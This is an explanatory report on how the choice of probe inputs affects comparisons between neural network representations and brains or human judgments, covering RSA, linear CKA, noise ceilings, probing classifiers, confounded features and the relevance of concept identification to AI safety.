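# How the Choice of Probe Inputs Shapes Conclusions About a Model's Internal Concepts

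## How a set of inputs is used to compare internal concepts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its designers specify how it learns from data but not what it learns, so the finished program contains no list of the concepts it uses. To identify these concepts, researchers have borrowed a method from neuroscience. They run a chosen set of inputs through the network, record the numbers it computes internally for each one, and compare those numbers with a record they already trust, such as the brain activity of people who looked at the same photographs. Each input is called a probe input, and the set is called the probe set (neuroscientists say "stimulus set"). The result is often a single score, which depends on the probe set even though it is easy to read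 as a fact about the network alone. The same two systems can score as alike on one probe set and as unlike on another.

### Activations, layers and concepts

A neural network computes in layers, each of which uses the numbers from the layer before it. A layer consists of units, which researchers loosely call neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. A layer of 1,000 neurons therefore produces one list of 1,000 numbers for a photograph of a dog and another for a photograph of a cup. Each list is the layer's representation of that input. Recordings from a brain region give a similar list, with one number for each measurement channel. A channel might be a single nerve cell or a voxel, the small block of tissue that is the unit of a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scan.

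Neuroscientists often reserve the word "representation" for activity that the system uses. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) defines a representation as a pattern of activity that serves to convey information, which implies that downstream neurons use that information to produce behaviour. Defining a representation as a list of numbers is the safer starting point, because researchers record those numbers directly but need separate evidence to show that the system uses them.

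There is less agreement on what it takes for a network to "have a concept". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. Examples include "a dog" and "words of praise", but a network may also have concepts that people have no name for. The word "bank" can mean a river bank or a financial institution, depending on the sentence, but the concept of a financial institution should stay recognisably the same from one sentence to the next.

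Much research also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept has its own fixed list of numbers, called a vector, and a representation is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with two neurons. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the representation of "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). In a well-known experiment consistent with this hypothesis, researchers amplified a component that encodes the Golden Gate Bridge inside the language model Claude, and the model kept mentioning the bridge and even described its own physical form as the bridge.

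The assumption is open to doubt. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) proposes that a concept's representation shifts with context, while the relations among these representations stay constant. Philosophers raise a different difficulty. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one criterion for having a concept is that it can be applied correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a neuron that responds to animals also responds to a teddy bear. The recorded activation would be the same whether the network has the concept "animal" and misapplied it or has the concept "furry thing" and applied it correctly.

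In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) imagine an experiment in which a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while a researcher looks for a neural response that represents ripeness. They separate four things that evidence can show about such a response: that it carries information about ripeness (sensitivity), that little besides ripeness makes it vary (specificity), that it carries no information about other features, such as the colour of the packaging (invariance), and that the decision to eat draws on it (functionality). They measure sensitivity as the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that disappears once one knows the response, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recordings can provide evidence about the first three, but functionality requires evidence about use, such as an experiment that alters the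 activity and tracks the effect on behaviour.

### The trusted reference

The trusted reference is the system whose concepts the researchers take as the standard, often a brain. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* compares the layers of vision networks with fMRI recordings from people, separately for 50 natural images, 40 artificial shapes and 10 letters of the alphabet. Human judgments, such as which objects resemble each other, can also be the reference. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* correlates such judgments with brain recordings and reports agreement as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after an image appeared.

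Labels are a cruder reference. People mark each input as containing a feature or lacking it, and the researcher checks whether the network's activations vary with the labels. The reference can also be another network, perhaps one that its developers already judge safe. All of these have weaknesses. Brain recordings are noisy, labels cover only the categories that somebody thought to mark, and a second network may have the same quirks as the one under study.

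### Two meanings of "probe"

In experiments generally, a probe is a stimulus that a researcher presents to a system to see how it responds. In machine learning, the word usually means a classifier. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses it for simple classifiers fitted to the activations of each layer, and later papers use "linear probe" or "probing classifier". Since the same experiment involves both stimuli and classifiers, "the choice of probe" can refer to either. This report uses "probe" only for inputs and calls the classifier a "detector".

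### Representational similarity analysis

*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a method of the same name (RSA) for comparing a vision model with a brain without knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which voxel. A layer may have 4,000 units and a brain region 300 voxels, with no given pairing between them. RSA therefore sets aside the individual units and voxels and keeps only the dissimilarities between inputs. The procedure has four steps.

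1. Present every probe input to both systems and record the representation that each system produces.
2. Within each system, take every pair of probe inputs and compute the distance between their two representations. A common choice is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists of numbers. As the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains, this distance is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites.
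3. Enter the distances in a square table, the dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column for each probe input.
4. Correlate the entries of one system's matrix with the matching entries of the other's.

Both matrices have one row and one column for each probe input, so they are the same size regardless of how many neurons or voxels were measured. Human similarity judgments, reaction times and confusion frequencies can be converted to distances in the same way, which lets RSA compare brains, models and behaviour.

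The correlation uses only the distances on one side of the matrix's diagonal. The diagonal compares each input with itself, so its entries are all zero, and the two halves of the matrix contain the same distances. For n probe inputs, that leaves n(n − 1)/2 distances, which is 6 for four inputs and 404,550 for the 900 stimuli in *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals*.

The kind of correlation also matters. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations, which measure only how closely the two systems agree on the order of the distances, from small to large. It does so because a brain scanner may stretch or compress the true distances in unknown ways, while a model may still put them in the right order.

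A high RSA score means that two systems arrange the probe inputs in a similar way, but their neurons may not match one by one. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that quite different sets of neurons can produce the same arrangement. Even a weak match can be statistically significant. When Nili and colleagues tested a range of candidate matrices against simulated brain data, all but one were significantly related to the reference, although several correlated with it only weakly.

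### Linear centered kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks with each other often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

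Here X is a table of the first system's activations, with n rows, one for each probe input, and p₁ columns, one for each neuron. Y is the corresponding table for the second system, with the same n inputs and p₂ neurons. The researcher first centres each column by subtracting its mean, so that each neuron's activations average to zero over the probe set. The symbol ⊤ means that rows and columns change places. Each entry of Y⊤X is therefore the product of two neurons' activations, one neuron from each system, summed over all n inputs. The double bars with the subscript F denote the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and a system compared with itself scores 1.

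The formula can be read as comparing similarities between probe inputs, as well as comparing neurons. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in two other tables, XX⊤ and YY⊤. Each table has n rows and n columns, and each entry measures how similar two probe inputs are within one system. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA, but it uses similarities instead of distances and includes the diagonal.

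Several older measures can fail when the probe set is too small. They are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation of the activations, meaning any reversible reweighting and mixing of neurons. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure cannot distinguish two representations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which can happen when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. CKA avoids this problem because it is unaffected only by rotations and uniform changes of scale.

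They also tested linear CKA on ten image networks, trained with the same ten-layer design from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer of another. The match should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA picked it 99.3% of the time, compared with between 1.4% and 45.4% for the earlier measures. The gap was specific to that type of image network. On transformers, the design behind today's language models, the earlier measures also did reasonably well.

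### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.35 between a model's matrix and the matrix from a brain region may be poor or excellent, depending on the noise ceiling, which is the highest score a perfect model could reach given the noise in the reference measurements. The ceiling is below 1 because brain recordings contain random error and people differ from each other.

The perfect model is unknown, so Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. For the upper bound, they average all participants' dissimilarity matrices, correlate this average with each participant's matrix, and take the mean of the correlations. The result is a little too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each participant's matrix with the average of the others' matrices. This result is a little too low because an average over fewer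 participants is less exact.

If the two estimates in the example were 0.32 and 0.40, the model at 0.35 would fit as well as these data can show. If they were 0.70 and 0.75, it would fail to capture much of the structure in the data. Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model when the best one falls short of the ceiling. When it reaches a ceiling far below 1, they recommend improving the measurements, which are too noisy to reveal any remaining faults. A model at the ceiling has matched what the recordings contain about the probe inputs, but the estimate doesn't cover any other inputs.

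### Two methods that use labelled inputs

RSA and CKA compare whole arrangements of inputs without examining individual neurons. A more direct approach is to name a neuron after the inputs that activate it. The researcher runs the probe set through the network, collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. According to Barez and colleagues, a convincing case for naming a neuron "blue" would require showing that its activation is large whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise, and that raising or lowering the activation shifts the network's output towards or away from blue things. But a researcher can check only some of the many inputs that don't contain the word, and the neuron may respond strongly to some of the rest. Individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which researchers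 call polysemanticity.

A detector tests for a concept across a whole layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the parts of the method: a model f, the representation that one of the model's layers produces for each input, a set of inputs with labels such as "noun" or "verb", and a simple classifier g that learns to predict the label from the representation while f stays fixed. If g predicts well, the researcher concludes that the layer contains information about the labelled property. Alain and Bengio trained detectors for object classes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest point they list. Belinkov stresses that a detector's success does not show whether the model uses the information the detector found.

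### A worked example with four inputs

Suppose a probe set contains four photographs, showing a dog, a cat, a car and a cup. System R, the trusted reference, responds only to whether a thing is alive. System M, the model under study, responds only to whether it has fur. For each system, the distance between two inputs is 0 if the system responds to them in the same way and 1 if it does not, and the distances between all pairs form a matrix. Neuroscientists also use such matrices. For example, *Top-down modulation of visual action perception* builds 0-or-1 matrices from single features of short videos, such as whether the actor uses a hand or a foot.

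System R groups the dog with the cat, which are alive, and the car with the cup, which are not:

| R (alive) | dog | cat | car | cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

System M groups the dog with the cat, which have fur, and the car with the cup, which have none:

| M (fur) | dog | cat | car | cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
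| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For both systems, the six entries above the diagonal are (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), in the order dog–cat, dog–car, dog–cup, cat–car, cat–cup, car–cup. Their mean is 2/3, so the deviations are −2/3 for the two zeros and 1/3 for the four ones. The correlation is the sum of the products of matching deviations, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. All three sums are 2 × 4/9 + 4 × 1/9 = 4/3, so the correlation is (4/3)/(4/3) = 1.

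A third system, W, shows that the method can tell systems apart. W responds only to whether a thing weighs more than ten kilograms, so it groups a large dog with the car and the cat with the cup. Its six entries are (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1), and their correlation with R's entries is −0.5. Including the diagonal zeros and the mirrored half would have made the correlation 0, which is why RSA leaves them out. The probe set therefore separates weight from life, but it cannot separate fur from life because the two are confounded, since everything alive in the set has fur.

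The other methods have the same problem. Suppose each system is a single neuron that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". After centring, the activations for dog, cat, car and cup are (½, ½, −½, −½) in both R and M, so linear CKA is 1. There is no noise, so the ceiling is also 1, and M reaches it. A researcher who named M's neuron after the inputs that activate it might well call it an "animal" neuron. A detector trained on M's activations to recognise living things would classify all four photographs correctly. These results are all arithmetically correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that M has the concept "alive".

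Belinkov writes a detector's performance as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where D_O is the data that trained the model and D_P is the labelled probe set. The other measures also depend on a probe set, though their usual notation omits it, so none of these quantities is a property of the model alone. An RSA score summarises pairs of probe inputs. CKA sums over the inputs after centring the activations on their averages across the set. Researchers name a neuron after the inputs that activate it, and the noise ceiling depends on how consistently participants respond to the same inputs.

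## Stating the claim and the inputs it is meant to cover

In the worked example, R responded to life and M to fur, yet their comparison gave a perfect score. That score supports the claim that R and M group the four photographs in the same way, but not the claim that both have the concept "alive". A researcher should therefore write down the claim before choosing any inputs, because the claim determines which inputs could refute it. The claim has to specify which inputs it covers and which differences between representations it ignores.

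### Three claims of rising strength

A high score may lead a researcher to make any of three claims:

1. The *probe-set claim*: the two systems agree on the inputs tested.
2. The *population claim*: they agree on the probed distribution, the population from which the probe set is a fair sample.
3. The *same-concept claim*: they have the same concept, so they would agree on any input, including unusual ones that nobody has sampled.

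The probe-set claim needs only accurate recordings, a correct calculation and, if the reference is a brain, a noise ceiling. It doesn't matter where the inputs came from.

For the population claim, the researcher must name the population, sample from it by a known procedure, and estimate how much the score would change with a different sample. Rare exceptions do little harm to this claim. Suppose one pet photograph in 1,000 shows a hairless cat, which R and M would classify differently. A random sample of 200 photographs has an 82% chance of containing no such cat (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), and a single one would hardly affect the average score.

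The same-concept claim is much easier to undermine. If we add a goldfish, which is alive and has no fur, to the four photographs, R and M disagree on the four of the ten pairs that include it, and the correlation between their matrices falls from 1 to 0.17. No finite probe set can prove the same-concept claim, since there is always another input to try. The best support comes from looking for inputs on which rival concepts would give different answers, and from evidence of how the system uses what it represents. A system can have a concept and misapply it, so the researcher should also say in advance which disagreements will count as mistakes, because otherwise any disagreement could be dismissed as one.

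### Concepts that agree on every observed case

Philosophers recognized long before anyone compared neural networks that two concepts can agree on every observed case and still differ. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. A gemmologist who has seen only green emeralds, all before t, has also seen only grue ones. These observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

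We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Goodman showed this with a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green", so we can't tell from the form of a definition which word is suspicious. Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in far more past predictions. But entrenchment is a fact about human habits. A network may pick up some of those habits from human data, but Goodman's argument does not guarantee that it will.

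The same trick works on any probe set. If we replace "examined before t" with "belongs to the probe set", we can define a system that matches the trusted reference on every probe input and differs from it on all other inputs, and the difference would not show up in any score computed on the probe set. That system is contrived, but a fur detector is realistic, and it passed the same test on the four photographs.

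Random sampling gives some protection against grue-like concepts, provided that the sample includes cases from both sides of the dividing line. It gives much less protection when two different concepts apply to almost all the same things. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which differ in meaning but are perhaps true of the same creatures. If they are, a system that detects hearts and a system that detects kidneys would agree on every animal in the world, making the population claim true and the same-concept claim false. There are exceptions, since a patient who lives on dialysis after losing both kidneys has a heart and no kidney. But a random sample of animals would almost never include such a patient, so a researcher who wanted to separate the two concepts would have to look for one or make up a case.

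### Human judgments that depend on the other items

When the trusted reference is human judgment, the reference itself may change with the probe set. A fixed network that processes photographs one at a time produces the same activations for a dog whatever else is in the set, but people may judge a pair of things differently in different company. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to a fourth. For Austria, both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, and only the remaining option differed:

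| Remaining option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary. Tversky proposed that people sort the items into groups and give more weight to the features that define those groups. In this example, Poland is grouped with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, it is grouped with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. The shift for Austria was extreme, and the average across 20 such pairs of sets was 9 percentage points.

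Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested a more mundane explanation. People who think Austria resembles the Nordic countries can all choose Sweden when Poland is offered instead of Norway, but they may split between Sweden and Norway when both are available. The Austrian figures fit this explanation well. Sweden's share fell by 35 points, but Sweden and Norway together drew 40%, only 9 points below Sweden's 49% alone. Evers and Lakens therefore also asked people to rank the options, because a ranking shows whether Sweden comes above Hungary wherever Norway is placed. When people chose among countries, the average shift was 7.8 points for Dutch students and 4.4 points for American online workers. In the rankings, it was −1.2 and 1.2 points, respectively. One of two experiments with drawn faces showed a clear shift in the rankings, of 17.5 points, but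 the four studies combined gave no reliable effect. Tversky, by contrast, had reported that ranking confirmed the original result.

Vote-splitting cannot explain another of Tversky's experiments, in which people rated the similarity of neighbouring countries on a 20-point scale. Average ratings were higher when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from one continent, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. So the evidence that context changes perceived similarity is weaker than it appears from the Austrian figures. But the percentage of people who pick Sweden plainly depends on the other options, so a researcher who uses such percentages as the trusted reference has to collect them again whenever the probe set changes.

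### What matching matrices leave open

Even with a stable reference, RSA compares only the relations between inputs and does not identify the features that produce them. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that a match therefore leaves open both what the two systems represent and how they represent it. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, rely on texture. Yet some such networks have dissimilarity matrices that resemble those of the human inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. This can happen because things with similar textures often have similar shapes, so either feature produces much the same matrix.

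Other philosophers draw stronger conclusions from a match. Kieval, whom Grujičić quotes, holds that the matrices of a model and a brain match because both contain the same causal patterns. The example of shape and texture counts against this as a general rule. A match is still evidence, because it rules out candidates that the probe set does not confound with the right answer, such as the system that responded to weight.

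The choice of distance measure adds a further uncertainty. Grujičić describes an fMRI study of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, in which people viewed faces at five angles between −90° and 90°. The study compared the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single view with the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as −45° and 45°. When the researchers measured dissimilarity as 1 minus the correlation, the data favoured the single-view hypothesis. When they used Euclidean distance, the two hypotheses fitted equally well. Euclidean distance includes the region's overall level of activity, which correlation ignores, so the conclusion depended on whether that level is part of the representation.

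Grujičić suggests finding out which distance is relevant by checking whether networks that score as similar also make similar errors, particularly on unusual images such as silhouettes. Altering the activity and observing the effect on recognition would be a stronger test.

### Which differences count as no difference

According to Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, every claim about representations has to state when two of them count as the same. They express this with groups, which in mathematics are collections of transformations that one can combine and reverse. The transformations they consider turn a representation h into

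$$h' = Ah + t$$

where the table A mixes or rescales the neurons' activations and the list t shifts them by fixed amounts. Their three main groups differ in what they allow A to do:

| Group | What A may do | What stays the same | A measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isometries | Rotate or reflect | Distances | Euclidean distance |
| Similarities | Also rescale all directions equally | Angles and ratios of distances | Linear CKA |
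| Affine transformations | Mix and stretch in any reversible way | Which points lie on a line | Canonical correlation analysis, an older alternative to CKA |

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents a dog as (0, 0), a cat as (1, 0) and a car as (0, 2). The dog is closer to the cat, at distance 1, than to the car, at distance 2. A second system has the same representations except that its first neuron's activations are four times as large, so the cat is at (4, 0) and the dog is now closer to the car. RSA with Euclidean distances and an ordinary correlation gives the two systems a score of −0.16. Yet dividing one of a detector's weights by four compensates for the stretch, so any category that can be detected in one system can also be detected in the other. The two systems are equivalent under affine transformations but not under similarity transformations. The claim that two systems contain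 the same information is therefore separate from the claim that they represent the same things as similar, and only the first is true here.

A larger group of transformations makes the claim stronger, because the result has to hold under more of them, but it leaves fewer quantities to measure. It can also make agreement trivial, as Kornblith et al. proved for wide layers and small probe sets.

The researcher is not entirely free to choose the group. In the attention step of a transformer, the network multiplies lists of numbers called queries by others called keys. Doubling every query and halving every key halves the distances between keys but leaves each product, and so the network's output, unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that such distances are a property of one particular setting of the network's parameters, not of the function it computes. They accept the objection that training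 produces one particular setting, whose geometry is a fact about the model people actually have. But they reply that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the geometry recurs across training runs. The objection is stronger in a safety audit, which usually concerns a single finished model.

A claim that models converge, such as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, must name the input distribution as well as the group of transformations it ignores, so that someone who disagrees knows where to look for a counterexample. A complete claim might read: "On photographs of household objects taken from online shops, the dissimilarities between pairs of images fall in nearly the same order in layer 12 of this model as in human ratings, ignoring rotation and uniform rescaling."

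### Why safety researchers want the same-concept claim

People want AI systems to respect things such as trees, cars and other people. These are human concepts that do not appear in a physicist's description of the world, and an AI system may divide the world up differently. Finding the parts of a model's internal description that correspond to human concepts is called ontology identification. It requires more than agreement on a probe set, because a system that acts on a concept will meet situations nobody tested. If its concept of a person matched the human one only in ordinary photographs, a rule about protecting people could fail in unusual cases where people most needed protection.

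The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect a closer match. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) states it in three parts. First, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information relevant far away from the system. Second, these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. Third, a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries. Wentworth's example is a box of bouncing balls. Chaos soon erases all information about the balls' exact starting positions, and only the total energy, number of balls and volume of the box remain useful for prediction. Any mind that predicts the box's behavior well would have reason to use those three quantities.

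*Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes part of this idea. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about their observations but explain those observations with different hidden variables, and gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variables are a function of the other's. Roughly, a variable qualifies if it can be recovered from separate parts of a system and if, once it is known, those parts carry no further information about each other. The temperature of a gas is an example because either half of the container reveals it and it accounts for what the halves have in common. The theorems still hold when the conditions are only approximately met, but a probe set can only partly check their assumption that the agents make the same predictions.

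In the discussion under the 2021 post, Wentworth argues that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with gaps between them, which would explain how people learn a word's meaning from a few examples. If he is right, "grue" is not a serious candidate, and a modest probe set could identify a concept by ruling out the few natural alternatives. The probe set would still have to distinguish between natural concepts, which may include both "alive" and "furry".

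One reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that short summaries work well, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one good set of them. Successful science supports the first, but competing schools of thought count against the second, which the safety argument needs. Another reader pointed out that people in the same environment form different concepts for different tasks. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators track the position of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding this. A third reader thought the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", which may depend on human instincts and their particular evolutionary history. Many of the concepts that matter in a safety audit, such as deception and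 consent, seem closer to justice.

Wentworth grants that different minds use different subsets of the natural abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may never need the concept of snow. The post also describes the hypothesis as an empirical claim that no tools could yet test. The reader who doubted uniqueness was still hopeful, because a model might learn many useful abstractions, including the human ones. Someone would then have to check which of the model's concepts was the human one, using inputs on which the candidates differ.

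## Separating features that occur together in the probe set

In the original four photographs, the living things all had fur and the nonliving things had none. Adding more photographs of the same kind would not separate the two features, because systems R and M would still score 1 on a thousand furry animals and a thousand hairless objects. The researcher has to add living things without fur and furry things that are not alive.

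### A crossed set for life and fur

A crossed design contains every combination of the features in question. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, so four photographs are enough:

| | Fur | No fur |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | dog | frog |
| Not alive | fur coat | cup |

R still responds only to life and M only to fur, but their distances now differ:

| | dog–frog | dog–coat | dog–cup | frog–coat | frog–cup | coat–cup |
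|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (alive) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M (fur) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As in the first example, the mean is 2/3 and the sum of squared deviations is 4/3. Four pairs have a 0 in one row and a 1 in the other, and each contributes −2/3 × 1/3 = −2/9 to the sum of products. The two pairs with a 1 in both rows contribute 1/9 each. The sum is −2/3, and the correlation is (−2/3)/(4/3) = −0.5.

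R and M are unrelated, not opposed, despite their score of −0.5. The score is negative because there is only one photograph per combination of life and fur. Both systems give a distance of 0 only when two photographs match in both features. Here each photograph matches only itself in both, and RSA leaves out the diagonal, where each photograph is compared with itself. So wherever R gives a 0, M must give a 1. System W, which responded to weight, likewise scored −0.5 against R because the original four photographs happened to include one for each combination of life and weight.

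Suppose we add a cat, a lizard, a fur hat and a spoon, so that each combination has two photographs. Of the 28 pairs, 4 now match in both features, 8 in life only, 8 in fur only and 8 in neither, and the correlation is −1/6, or about −0.17. With k photographs per combination, 2k(k − 1) pairs match in both features and there are 2k² pairs of each other kind, which gives

$$r=-\frac{1}{2(2k-1)}$$

For k = 10, r is −0.03. As k grows, the four kinds of pair become equally common, so R's distance for a pair carries less information about M's and the correlation tends to 0. A researcher with a small crossed set should therefore compare the score with the value that unrelated features would give, which may be well below 0.

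Linear CKA includes the diagonal and doesn't have this quirk. The centred activations for dog, frog, coat and cup, in that order, are (½, ½, −½, −½) for R and (½, −½, ½, −½) for M. Their products sum to 0, so CKA is 0, and it stays 0 however many photographs each combination has. A detector trained on M's activations to recognise living things would do no better than guessing, because M produces the same number for the dog as for the coat.

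Most real probe sets lie between a perfect confound and a full crossing. Suppose that half the items are alive, and that 90% of the living things and 10% of the others have fur. The correlation between the two features is then 0.8, and in a large set both RSA and linear CKA give R and M a score of 0.8², or 0.64, even though the two systems have no feature in common. Partial crossing helps a good deal because the score is the square of the correlation, so halving the correlation to 0.4 cuts the score to 0.16. This rule assumes that each feature is present in half the items, but *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* (2018) cites a similar quadratic relation for normally distributed data.

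### False agreement in networks and brains

R and M are toy systems. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, ran four studies to test whether anything similar happens with real images and thousands of neurons. They describe two effects. In the *mimic effect*, systems that respond to different features have similar dissimilarity matrices because the features are confounded in the probe set. In the *modulation effect*, the score for the same two systems changes with the probe set. R and M show both effects, with a score of 1 on the original photographs and −0.5 on the crossed ones.

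When there are many categories, a feature can predict an image's category just by differing from one category to the next, but to produce a high RSA score it must also reproduce the pattern of distances between categories. For example, if dogs are close to cats and far from ships in shape, they must also be close to cats and far from ships in texture. Dujmović and colleagues call such a feature a second-order confound. With only two groups, any feature that separates them meets this condition, which is why fur was so easily confounded with being alive.

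Their first study uses two formulas instead of networks. Each input is a point with two coordinates. One formula computes the similarity of two points from the straight-line distance between them (a radial basis function kernel), and the other takes the cosine of the angle between them as seen from the origin. The first dataset, labelled birds and bicycles, has two clusters of 50 points centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 units apart and their cosine is 16/65, or about 0.25, so both formulas separate the clusters and their similarity matrices correlate strongly. The second dataset, dogs and airplanes, has clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine is 1. The distance formula still separates these clusters, but the cosine formula mostly merges them, so the correlation is low.

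The second study uses VGG-16, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network on the ordinary photographs. They trained others on copies in which the location of a single coloured pixel indicated the category, with one location for airplanes, another for dogs and so on. In one condition, they chose the ten locations so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. In two other conditions, the two sets of distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

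The pixel-trained networks classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and performed near chance when it was missing, while the ordinary network was equally accurate either way. Although the networks classified photographs in different ways, those from the matched condition had RSA scores with the ordinary network close to the noise ceiling on images with the pixel, about as high as the scores between two ordinary networks. The scores were much lower in the other two conditions, and all of them were low on images without the pixel. The high scores are slightly inflated by the choice of images. Because CIFAR-10 images vary so much within a category, the researchers computed the scores from the five images in each category that were closest to its average activation pattern.

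The third study used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques as its reference. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. This time a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels revealed the category, and the researchers arranged the patches to follow the distances in the monkeys' matrix. They trained these networks from scratch, so that no earlier training on natural images could account for a match. The networks relied entirely on the patch, yet matched the monkey cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. The score dropped when the researchers arranged the patches differently.

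The patches appeared only in the networks' copies of the images, so the monkeys never saw them. This makes the match more surprising, but it also makes the experiment a poor imitation of a natural confound, which both systems would encounter. In both this study and the previous one, the researchers also consulted the reference matrix before placing the confound, whereas the features in ordinary photographs are not fitted to a monkey's cortex.

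Dujmović and colleagues addressed that objection in the fourth study. They took a well-known set of images of bodies, faces and inanimate objects, for which recordings from human inferior temporal cortex had already been published. They placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of categories alone, without consulting those recordings. The pixels for living things were near each other and far from those for inanimate objects, and among living things, the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Averaged over five such arrangements, networks trained with these pixels matched human cortex on 92 test images as well as a network trained on natural images did. Networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

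This is the most worrying of the four results, because many features follow the hierarchy of categories without anyone arranging it. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so any of the three might produce the match. Dujmović and colleagues call the mistaken inference "not just possible but also probable", which goes further than their evidence. Their simulations show that a confound can produce scores as high as the published ones, but not that one did, as they concede in their discussion of limitations.

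### What defenders of RSA can say

Dujmović and colleagues object to inferring a shared mechanism from a high RSA score, not to RSA itself. They argue that RSA works well when the researcher builds a matrix from an explicit hypothesis, such as "this region responds to brightness", and compares it with the data. The comparison becomes hard to interpret when the matrix comes from another complex system responding to rich images, because then nobody knows which features produced the matrix.

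Holists offer a philosophical defence by rejecting the distinction between a representation and its pattern of similarities. They hold that an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other states, so two systems with matching matrices represent the world alike by definition. The pixel network and the monkey cortex would then count as alike. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even a holist has to explain the modulation effect, because the relations change with the images. A holist could answer that only the relations over all possible inputs matter, but that amounts to the same-concept claim, which no finite probe set can prove.

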